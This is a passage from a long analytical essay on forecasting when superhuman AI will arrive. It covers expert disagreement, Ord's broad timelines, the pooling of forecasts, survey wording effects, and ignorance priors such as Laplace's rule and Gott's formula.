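MIRI would be right to find a wait of more than twenty years surprising if two innovations remain and one arrives every five years, but not if five remain, or if two remain and the pace is the slower one. MIRI presents the number needed as a guess and says only that such innovations land "occasionally", though it expects more money and more researchers to speed things up. The recent record is thin and can be read in more than one way. The transformer dates from 2017, and around 2024 developers learned to improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. If that was as big an innovation as the transformer, the last gap was about seven years. Alexander thinks it was a smaller step, in which case the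 current gap has already lasted nine years.

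## A wide spread of dates as a sign of missing information

Well-informed people give dates for superhuman AI that lie decades apart, and some of them treat the spread itself as evidence. Their argument has five steps:

1. Serious estimates of when AI will surpass humans run from about a year to about a century.
2. The people who make these estimates are well informed and have much the same evidence.
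3. Evidence that settled the matter would have drawn the estimates together.
4. So the information that would settle it is missing.
5. So anyone's own timeline should be a broad distribution, with substantial probability on dates decades apart.

Unlike the arguments from ignorance above, this one is only about how wide a forecast should be, not whether AI is near or far off.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

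Toby Ord gives the fullest version of the argument in his Forethought essay. He forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this level because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

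Ord doesn't think forecasters are ignoring the evidence. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected AGI in ten to twenty years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of it within thirty. By January 2025, Dario Amodei was saying that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, while many defenders of long timelines had come down to ten or twenty years. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast fell from about fifty years away to about five over a five-year period. Both camps have shortened their timelines, but they still disagree. The short timelines have since moved again, and *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year.

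Ord gives two reasons why this disagreement calls for a broad forecast. First, anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that the informed people who disagree with them see things more clearly, "when that actually happens half the time". Second, many of those people come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is in a good position to judge.

His other reason is that the experts are unsure themselves. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI compiled in 2023, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide. That same year, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks it would be reasonable for a reader to mix the three.

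Ord also suspects that some of the public disagreement is about emphasis. His distribution supports both the people who worry about catastrophe, who stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, and those with more conservative views, who stress that ten or twenty years is more likely.

In the August 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord went through fourteen common mistakes. Several are mistakes in reading forecasts, such as quoting the central date without the error bars, dismissing experts who dissent, and using the same word for very different things. Others are assumptions that research consists mainly of programming, that the current benchmark is the last one, or that all the important AI abilities will arrive together. Ord still preferred "We don't know" to any single year. He couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months,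 or even that some company had already built it in secret, though he thought that unlikely.

Saying "we don't know" is more useful when it comes with a list of the specific unknowns, and Ord offers a partial one. He doesn't know whether researchers can reach very advanced AI by hill-climbing, which means making small changes to current systems and keeping whatever helps. If they can, AI that takes over the work could improve itself explosively. But progress may instead need rare new ideas, which today's systems have not shown they can supply. In a separate piece from the same month, Wiblin lists the gap between AI's performance on clean, well-specified tasks and on messy real-world work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

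### How much of the spread is disagreement

Forecasts can span a wide range of dates because forecasters disagree with each other, because each is unsure, or both. Suppose three experts have median dates for AGI of 3, 10 and 30 years from now. Arrival times have long right tails, so it is easier to work with the natural logarithm of the number of years. Suppose each expert's uncertainty on this scale is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that each 80% interval runs from the median divided by 3.6 to the median multiplied by 3.6.

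Someone who trusts the three equally can pool them by averaging the probabilities they give to each date. The variance of the pool (the square of its standard deviation) then splits exactly into two parts:

*total variance = average variance within experts + variance between their central estimates*

The variance within experts is 1. The natural logarithms of 3, 10 and 30 are 1.10, 2.30 and 3.40, with a mean of 2.27. The variance between experts is the average squared distance from that mean, which is 0.88. The total variance is therefore 1.88, and the experts would remove 47% of it if they settled their disagreement.

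| Forecast | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short expert | 3 years | 0.8 to 11 years |
| Middle expert | 10 years | 2.8 to 36 years |
| Long expert | 30 years | 8 to 108 years |
| Equal pool | 9.7 years | 1.6 to 57 years |

Even if everyone adopted the middle expert's forecast, their interval would still run from under three years to thirty-six. Agreement among forecasters therefore doesn't show that they know the date. If each expert's standard deviation were instead 0.1, the pool would still be wide, but disagreement would account for 99% of its variance, and at least two of the three experts would be very confident and badly wrong. The pooled forecast is wide in both cases, so a reader has to look at the individual forecasts to tell them apart.

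The width also depends on how the forecasts are pooled. Taking the median of the three probabilities at each date gives the middle expert's forecast, with an interval of 2.8 to 36 years, compared with 1.6 to 57 years when the probabilities are averaged. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the median also always gave a more concentrated distribution than the mean in real survey answers. He preferred the median for convenience, with very low confidence that it was an improvement.

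Adamczewski reanalysed the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. By Adamczewski's calculation, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that full automation of human work would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which shows how unsure a typical respondent was. The researchers also disagreed a great deal with each other. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

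On one question, whether all occupations would be automated by 2080 or 2100, many researchers gave probabilities near zero and many others near 100%. Ord's point that the experts are themselves unsure doesn't apply to these researchers, who were close to certain. Yet averaging the answers gives a curve that looks like modest uncertainty.

### Different questions, different dates

Some of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. The survey published in 2017 found a wide gap between the dates for "every task" and "every occupation", and Grace and colleagues found it again when they repeated the questions in 2023. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same, but they are 69 years apart.

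Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest as possible causes the order of the questions and an instruction, given only to the tasks group, to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival, and the other half gave the chance of arrival by certain years. For the automation of all tasks, the first group put even odds at 17 years out and the second at 34. The forms were assigned at random, so the two groups probably knew about the same amount about AI, and missing facts about AI can't explain the twofold difference. Many respondents probably had no settled timeline and put one together when asked, which is a different kind of ignorance from the one in the argument.

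These answers are now out of date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, describes the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon", but the 2023 results appear to be the latest published. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel from spring 2026 is more recent but uses yet another definition of AGI. Its superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, had a median of 2047, only three years before the experts' 2050.

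Some forecasts don't define AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without saying what would count, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (which asks whether the forecast "AGI 2027" can be scored). That date is 23 years before the panel's median, and nobody can say how much of the gap is real disagreement rather than a difference in definition.

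However, differences in wording cannot explain the whole spread. Adamczewski also reports the raw answers to one version of the tasks question, which asked for the chance that machines could do every task within twenty years. Researchers who all read this same version gave a median answer of 30%, but the middle 70% of them ranged from 4% to 75%.

### Missing facts, chance and copying

The argument also assumes that forecasters who disagree have much the same evidence, but in practice they may notice different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Those with high estimates often cited a remark by the head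 of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one, which those with low estimates mostly didn't mention or dismissed as corporate talk. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved using AI. That should bring both groups close to certainty, as the argument predicts will happen when forecasters get information they lacked.

But people can also interpret the same evidence differently. METR (2025) noted that efforts to measure AI's ability to do AI research were making some progress, but that experts still disagreed significantly about what the measurements implied. It therefore worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what they would predict given various hypothetical results. If forecasters disagree about what a result means, collecting more results of the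 same kind may not resolve the disagreement. They would need a better theory of how measured ability relates to AI's effects in the world.

In the November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, made after METR's assessment of Anthropic, all six authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. This partly supports the idea that strong evidence narrows the spread, but the six work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six people who had never met.

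Chance can also produce a wide spread. Suppose that each year someone draws a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is marked, and AGI arrives when a marked ball is drawn. The median is the seventh year, and the 80% interval runs from the first year to the twenty-second. Forecasters who knew everything about the urn would all give this distribution, and no further research would narrow it. Real timelines contain some chance of this kind. Ord mentions that China may have invaded Taiwan by 2035, cutting the West off from its largest source of chips, and no one can determine from the facts available today whether it will.

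Chance makes each forecast broad without making forecasters disagree. If they disagree while meaning the same thing by AGI, at least some of them lack information or have reasoned badly from it. Disagreement is therefore better evidence of missing information than breadth is. Finding that information could narrow the spread only partly, because the part that comes from chance will remain until events resolve it.

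Forecasters who copy one another can instead make the spread too narrow. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a 2025 written debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both worry about the dangers of AI. Demski says his timelines depend heavily on whom he has talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence is decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talks to Kokotajlo.

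Suppose seven people adopt the forecast of the expert with short timelines in the example above, and a survey counts all ten respondents equally. The variance between forecasters falls from 0.88 to 0.55 and the pooled median drops from 9.7 years to 3.9, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, tries to avoid contributing to this effect by publishing probabilities close to what he would think without deferring to others. When he does defer, his distribution gets a little wider.

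### Averaging the experts or judging their arguments

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about it. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when they reach different answers. On the conciliatory view, each should move towards the other's answer. In an example from David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their own answer. On the steadfast view, a person who has reasoned correctly may keep their answer, because someone else's mistake doesn't change what the evidence supports.

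Ord's argument is conciliatory, and it is strongest for readers who can't check the forecasters' reasoning. Those who can would do better to check it than to split the difference, just as the friends in the restaurant would do better to use a calculator. Forecasters may also not be peers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had come closer than superforecasters over the previous eighteen months, which is a reason to give the two groups unequal weight.

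However, it takes an extreme degree of self-trust to get back to a narrow forecast. Suppose the expert with a median of 3 years gives some weight to the other two, divided equally between them:

| Weight on own forecast | Resulting median | Chance of more than 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 1% |
| 90% | 3.4 years | 4% |
| 50% | 6.8 years | 16% |
| 33% | 9.7 years | 22% |

An expert who is 90% sure that their own judgment is right, and that the experts who disagree are wrong, can keep almost the same median date. But they should think a wait of more than thirty years is about four times as likely as they did before considering the disagreement.

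Benson-Tilsen reaches a broad distribution without any averaging. He understood Demski to be giving about a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, and asked what evidence could justify so much confidence. He would have disagreed with 15% too, but would have found it less strange. He argues that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas that a computer doesn't contain by default, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them. He therefore favors a fairly uninformed view, with probability spread over a long period.

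People who expect AGI soon often reason that because AI keeps mastering new tasks, it will also master truly novel ones. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies this step. He thinks most people have noticed that large language models are surprisingly capable, but not that fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than people had supposed. He also does not expect AI to speed up the search for the missing ideas very much. Most researchers never have an idea of this kind, so giving them ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many. He put the chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%.

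Demski granted several of the weaknesses. When he asked a model a textbook question about category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, he found no fault with the explanation, but the model made basic mistakes on a slightly unfamiliar question. He doubted that the weaknesses were fundamental. The companies had already changed their methods twice, first by training models on human judgements of their answers and then by training them to reason on problems with checkable solutions. Researchers can also keep trying to make AI more capable, however often they fail. And AI does not need to be creative to take over the routine parts of research, which would give human researchers more time for new ideas.

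Like Lifland, Demski expects growth in computing power to slow, and he thinks this will make the yearly chance of superintelligence fall sharply after about 2030. His forecast is therefore broad but uneven, with a hump in the next few years and a long tail.

The two never found the premise on which they differed. Benson-Tilsen kept asking what Demski saw in the evidence. Demski compared this to two people squinting at a distant shape, one of whom thinks it is a truck and the other a grain silo. He said that asking "what do you think you see?" is unproductive, and that it would help more to ask about details, such as where the wheels are. If two careful people who know each other's arguments can't say why they differ, some of the missing information may be in intuitions that neither can put into words.

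Part of Benson-Tilsen's evidence is now weaker, because AI systems have proved open conjectures and so can clearly do more than repeat textbooks. But his main claim was about creating new ideas. Owen and Bye got poor results when they asked models to invent a machine-learning technique, which still supports that claim. In July 2026 Ord also thought that AI had not shown it could invent a new branch of mathematics, as opposed to proving statements within an existing one.

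The last step is the weakest, because Benson-Tilsen equates "smeared out" timelines with long ones, and a person can spread probability over a century and still put a lot of it early. Ord's broad distribution has about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. In earlier figures, which he introduced as little more than guesses, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI only a 3–10% chance within the next ten to fifteen years, with a median around 2075. Both men recommend broad distributions, but their medians are almost four decades apart, so a forecaster can't work out where to put the median just from knowing that information is missing.

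### Acting on a broad timeline

Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing uncertainty. When experts find many dates credible, officials may pick the most convenient one, which often leads to the safe uncertainty fallacy. Or they may wait for the experts to agree, which Ord thinks probably won't happen until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible. Ord compares their position to that of a mayor whose town lies next to a volcano. If some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more, the mayor needs an evacuation plan now and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava.

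He recommends hedging, which here means putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. He thinks governments do far too little of this, but he sees a risk that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

If superhuman AI arrives as late as 2035, other companies may lead the field by then, China may have a strong chip industry of its own, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed what voters will accept. Plans that depend on who is in power today would then be less useful, and slow projects would be more useful. Ord has experience with slow projects. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give part of their income to charity, and seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members.

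With a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, a book that takes about five years from planning to having an effect keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord had thought for a time that it was too late to write another. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

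How much a slow project loses depends on the forecast. The three experts above put the chance that AI arrives within five years at 70%, 24% and 4%, and pooling their forecasts equally gives 33%. If a five-year project is worthless once AI has arrived, the expert with the shortest timeline should choose it only if it would otherwise do at least 3.3 times as much good as an alternative that does its good immediately. Someone who uses the pooled forecast should require only 1.5 times as much. Ord points out that the best projects often differ in value by far more than this, sometimes by a factor of ten or a hundred.

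Greenblatt accepted that timelines should be broad but thought that most people should still aim their work at short ones. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also argued that work has more leverage if AI comes soon, because fewer people are preparing for that case, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. He expected work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI came late, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI came soon.

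Part of this dispute is about probabilities. Suppose one kind of work helps only if AI comes within five years and another only if it comes later. With Ord's 20% chance of early AI, the short-term work is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good when AI comes early as the long-term work would when AI comes late. With a 50% chance, it only has to do more good. Greenblatt's 50% is for a different milestone, so the comparison is rough. If the short-term work also does half as much good as the long-term work when AI comes late, the threshold at Ord's 20% falls from four times to two. Greenblatt's claim about transfer therefore matters about as much as his claim about leverage.

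Ord agrees that short-term work has special advantages, but he rejects advice that everyone should do it. He wants people to specialise, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible timeline. He thinks someone well placed to achieve something now should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up. He adds that people may avoid long projects, even when they are good bets, because they fear feeling foolish if AI makes the work obsolete.

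Another critic disputed Ord's claim that the AI safety community is already hedging strongly against early arrival. The critic argued that researchers are less likely to have worked out how to make AI safe if it comes soon, so a real hedge would put more effort into delaying it. This critic also complained that research on the other problems AI might cause almost never considers how anyone would solve them with only a few years left, and thought the best answer was to pause development. In the August interview Ord went further and called for a moratorium on superintelligence that would stay in place unless society decided there was a compelling case for lifting it. He acknowledged that it could backfire if computing power piled up and many developers waited just below the limit, ready to race when it ended.

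## Priors meant to express ignorance

Ord and Benson-Tilsen differ on where to put the median of a broad distribution. A forecaster could use a rule for turning ignorance into probabilities to place it. Statisticians have several such rules and call the resulting distributions ignorance priors. Under these priors, the chance that AGI arrives within ten years ranges from 5% to 91%, depending on choices that someone who knew nothing would have no basis for making.

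### Equal chances on unequal scales

Under the principle of indifference, the oldest of these rules, people with no grounds for preferring one outcome to any other should believe equally in each (Norton 2008, *Ignorance and Indifference*). For a die, that means a probability of one-sixth for each face.

As with Alexander's alien starship, though, the answer often depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Norton takes an example from John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its name. If we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, indifference gives a probability of 1/3 that he comes from France. If we instead list the options as France and the British Isles, the probability is 1/2. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, shows the same problem with a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The probability that an edge is 1 cm or less is 1/2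 if we spread belief evenly over lengths, 1/4 over the areas of the faces, and 1/8 over volumes.

The same applies to dates. Suppose someone knows only that AGI is between 1 and 100 years away. Spreading belief evenly over the years gives a 9% chance that it arrives within ten. But the same person could think in terms of speed, the share of the work that remains today that researchers finish each year. Arrival in 100 years means a speed of 1% a year, and arrival in ten years means 10%. Spreading belief evenly over speeds from 1% to 100% gives a 91% chance of arrival within ten years, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

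### Not knowing the order of magnitude

Spreading belief evenly on a logarithmic scale removes this particular conflict. Ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are then equally likely, so 1 to 10 years is as likely as 10 to 100. The chance of arrival within ten years is 50% whether the person thinks in years or in speeds, because ranges with equal ratios in years also have equal ratios in speeds. Van Fraassen explains that for a quantity that is always positive, this is the only way to spread belief that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement.

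A log-uniform distribution, which spreads belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, suits someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of the wait. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, a 2024 paper on how long alien civilisations might send out detectable signals, describes the distribution this way. Spreading belief evenly over the next 1,000 years puts 90% on a wait of more than a century, although it looks modest. A log-uniform distribution from 1 to 1,000 years gives a third each to waits of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years.

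But the scale needs end points. There are infinitely many tenfold steps between zero and infinity, so without limits each would get no probability at all, and the limits make a large difference:

| Belief spread evenly over | Range | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0 to 100 years | 10% |
| Logarithm of years | 1 to 1,000,000 years | 17% |
| Logarithm of years | 1 to 1,000 years | 33% |
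| Logarithm of years | 1 to 100 years | 50% |
| Logarithm of years | 1 month to 1,000 years | 51% |

Someone who chooses a range of 1 to 100 years rules out AGI arriving within a year or after more than a century. A person who is ignorant of when AGI will arrive has no basis for either bound.

The starting point of the scale also matters. The logarithmic figures above all measure time from today. Suppose we instead measure it from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and spread belief evenly over the logarithm of 1 to 1,000 years. The first 70 years have passed and are ruled out, so the chance of arrival in the next ten years is log(80/70) ÷ log(1,000/70), or 5%, compared with 33% for the same range measured from today.

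Van Fraassen reports a similar failure found by the philosopher Peter Milne. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. A log-uniform prior on water's share of the total gives a 27% chance that at least half the liquid is water. A log-uniform prior on the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. Log-uniform priors give the same probabilities when every time is multiplied by a constant, as in a change from years to months, but not when a constant is added, as happens if the clock starts seventy years earlier.

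### Laplace's rule in 1956

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession seems to avoid these choices by learning from experience. It estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed:

*chance of success next time = (successes so far + 1) ÷ (trials so far + 2)*

If each year of AI research is a trial, seventy failures give a 1 in 72 chance of success in the coming year, or 1.4%. The chance of ten more failures is the product of the yearly chances of failure, which simplifies to 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is 12.3%.

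In 1956, before any trials, the rule gives (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 2), or a 50% chance of AGI in the first year. The chance of ten straight failures is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so the rule gives a 91% chance of AGI by 1966, which few people would accept as an expression of ignorance.

The trouble comes from the rule's prior, which treats every yearly chance of success from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It therefore puts half its probability on yearly chances above 50%. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that this prior makes a chance between 0% and 0.01% no likelier than one between 34.56% and 34.57%, although many processes rarely succeed. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* adds that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it starts them at 50%. Tom Davidson's fix lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial,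 as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains.

The rule also depends on what counts as a trial, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out. Here is the chance of AGI within ten years for three choices:

| Length of one trial | Judged in 1956 | Judged after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
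| One month | 99.2% | 12.5% |

By 2026 the length of a trial hardly matters, because seventy years of failure outweigh the prior, but it did matter in 1956, when there was no evidence yet.

### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same number by a different argument. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. Gott therefore gave even odds that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit, according to Gott's account, which the physicist Carlton Caves, a critic of the method, quotes in *Predicting Future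 Duration from Present Age*.

The general formula follows in two steps. Suppose something has lasted *T* years. It will last more than *t* further years only if the *T* years so far are less than *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*) of its total life. A randomly chosen moment has exactly that chance of falling so early. So:

*chance that it ends within the next t years = t ÷ (t + T)*

For AI, the period in question is the seventy years people have spent trying without success. The chance that it ends within ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%. The median is another seventy years, which gives 2096, and the 80% interval runs from about 8 to 630 more years.

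Gott first published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which gives the human species a total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years with 95% confidence. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott reports a test on the 313 world leaders who were in power the day the 1993 paper appeared. The formula's 95% interval for each leader's remaining time in office runs from 1/39 to 39 times the time already served. By 2003 it had been right for 295 leaders and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.55%.

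This is good evidence that the formula works for a random sample of things in progress. The formula is less informative about any particular case, because the top of its interval is 1,521 times the bottom. For the wait for AGI, the interval runs from under two years to 2,730 years. Gott agrees that better information gives a narrower interval. In May 1993 the formula predicted that Bill Clinton would be president for another 3 to 4,953 days. The constitution and the record of earlier presidents narrowed that range to 226 to 2,796 days, and Clinton left office after 2,795.

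A baseball example shows how leaving out such information can change a forecast. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series for 79 years, and Gott's formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, notes that giving them the same chance each year as every other major-league club yields 26%. They won in 2005. One win can't show which figure was better, but the 26% figure accounts for the obvious fact that many clubs compete for the title each year, which Gott's formula ignores.

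Caves's main objection is that Gott's argument holds only for someone who doesn't yet know the thing's age. Suppose we know that a process now under way takes eighty years in total. Before learning when it began, we should give even odds that it is less than half over. Once we learn that it began seventy years ago, we know that it has ten years left, and assuming that our moment is random adds nothing. In general, knowing the age rules out all shorter total durations and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Gott's formula is therefore correct only for a prior in which the chance of lasting longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time. Caves concludes that people should use it only for things with no identifiable time scale.

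Gott defends such a prior with a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in an unknown town sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams there are. Jeffreys starts with a log-uniform prior, under which the probability of *n* trams is proportional to 1/*n*. If there are *n* trams, the chance of seeing number 100 is 1/*n*. Multiplying the two gives 1/*n*², which implies a 50% chance of at least 200 trams and matches Gott's formula.

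Caves replies that for durations the second 1/*n* cancels out, because a person is more likely to find a long process under way than a short one. Gott accepts this when the prior comes from data but not when it is meant to be vague. Gott's reasoning gives a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years. With Caves's correction, a log-uniform prior from 1 to 1,000 years after 1956 gives the 5% calculated earlier.

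The present may also not be a random moment in the history of AI. Gott wouldn't use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Similarly, people may be asking about AGI in 2026 because AI has just improved a great deal. If so, the formula gives too late a date.

### A rule that does not depend on the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil derive *t* ÷ (*t* + *T*) without assuming a random moment. They suppose that successes arrive at random at a constant but unknown average rate, λ, and look for a prior on λ that stays the same when someone switches from years to months. It is proportional to 1/λ. After *S* successes in *T* years, the chance of no success in the next *t* years is then:

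*(1 + t/T)*⁻ˢ

With no successes, *S* is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance of continued failure, however long researchers keep trying. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd and add one imaginary success. The chance of continued failure is then *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*), so the chance of AGI within ten years is again 12.5%.

They support this addition in two ways. First, they apply Laplace's rule to shorter and shorter trials, and the table above shows the results approaching 12.5%. Second, they use a prior from computer science that gives more weight to simpler programs. For programs that print a run of zeros and then switch to ones, this prior makes the chance of a run of length *k* proportional to 1/*k*². After a long run of zeros, it gives the same formula.

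The arithmetic is right, and one imaginary success is a reasonable choice, but independence from the unit of time doesn't require it. Adding half a success or two successes also gives a formula that depends only on the ratio of *t* to *T*. After seventy years, half a success gives a 6.5% chance of success in the next ten years, one gives 12.5% and two give 23.4%. Laplace's rule leads to one because its own prior already includes one.

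The formula rests on other assumptions too:

- AGI will arrive eventually. The chance of failure shrinks towards zero as the years pass, which leaves no room for "never".
- A year of research in 1960 counted for as much as a year does now. If half of all the work since 1956 took place in the past ten years, and the next ten bring as much again, counting work instead of years gives 33%.
- The search began in 1956. If it began in 2006, around the start of modern deep learning, the chance is also 33%.
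- The forecaster knows nothing else that bears on the date.

The formula also still gives somewhat absurd forecasts when research has just begun, as it had in 1956. After a single year, it gives a 91% chance of success in the next ten. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* defends simple rules of this kind as a last resort. Anyone estimating how long a building will stand should use what they know about other buildings, but the simple rule would be reasonable for someone who had never seen one.

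### Whether less knowledge means a later date

People often assume that a forecaster who is less sure should give a later date. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, shows why this doesn't follow. Keep the median at 20 years and increase the standard deviation of the logarithm:

| Standard deviation | Within 5 years | After 80 years | Most likely time | Median | Mean |
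|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 16 years | 20 years | 23 years |
| 1.0 | 8% | 8% | 7 years | 20 years | 33 years |
| 1.5 | 18% | 18% | 2 years | 20 years | 62 years |

The chance of arrival within five years rises about sixtyfold, and so does the chance of a wait of more than eighty years, because 5 is a quarter of 20 and 80 is four times 20. The mean arrival time moves later because a few very long waits raise it, while the most likely time moves earlier.

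So the effect of admitting more uncertainty depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the most likely time had stayed at 16 years while the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 1.5, the median would have risen from 20 years to 148. If the mean had stayed at 23 years instead, the median would have fallen to 7. Someone who says "2028, but I'm not sure" is probably holding the most likely year fixed, which may be why doubt seems to make the expected date later.

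Yudkowsky (2021) gives the opposing view to an invented critic called Humbali in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue that mostly criticises attempts to date AGI from the computing power of the brain. Humbali notes that Yudkowsky seems to expect AGI well before 2050, the median in Cotra's report. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and is highest when every option is equally likely. A forecast with an earlier median packs more probability into each year, so it has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that because Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards maximum entropy, and so towards a later date.

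Yudkowsky answers that this proves too much. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so an ignorance prior might put the median 50,000 years from now. That distribution has far more entropy than one centred on 2050, and Humbali agrees that it is less confident. But it implies roughly a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years. (Gott's formula gives 98%.) Humbali admits that anyone who said so would seem wildly overconfident.

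Humbali then retreats to the view that a median of about thirty years is as uncertain as anyone can be. On this view, a later median amounts to saying that AGI probably won't come within thirty years, and an earlier one to saying that it probably will, so anyone with doubts should move towards Humbali's own forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky replies that this forecast is just another guess, and that he has already allowed for being wrong in either direction. He does shift his dates a little later, but only because events have tended to take longer than he expected. Unlike the mere possibility of error, that pattern is evidence about the direction of his errors.

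The mathematics supports him, because entropy keeps rising as the range of possible years grows. Thirty equally likely years have an entropy of 4.9 bits, a hundred have 6.6 and a hundred thousand have 16.6. Since someone can always add more years, there is no maximum to move towards. Even with an upper limit, the distribution with the most entropy depends on the scale used, as a comment on *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* notes about entropy in general. Between 1 and 1,000 years, that distribution has a median of about 500 years on a linear scale, but only 32 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 years are equally likely. A forecaster with a median of a century would therefore have to move it later on the linear scale and earlier on the logarithmic one.

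Humbali's argument is partly sound. Forecasters who think their model might be wrong need to decide what they would believe without it, and that fallback can move the date. For example, a forecaster with a median of 5 years and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale might see a 20% chance that the model is worthless, and in that case fall back on Gott's formula. The median would rise only to 5.7 years, but the chance of a wait of more than thirty years would go from almost nothing to 14%. If the original median were 200 years, the same doubt would lower it to 186 and raise the chance of AGI within thirty years to 6%. Doubt moves each forecast towards the fallback, so a critic who wants to change the date has to defend the fallback.

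### Whether ignorance is a probability at all

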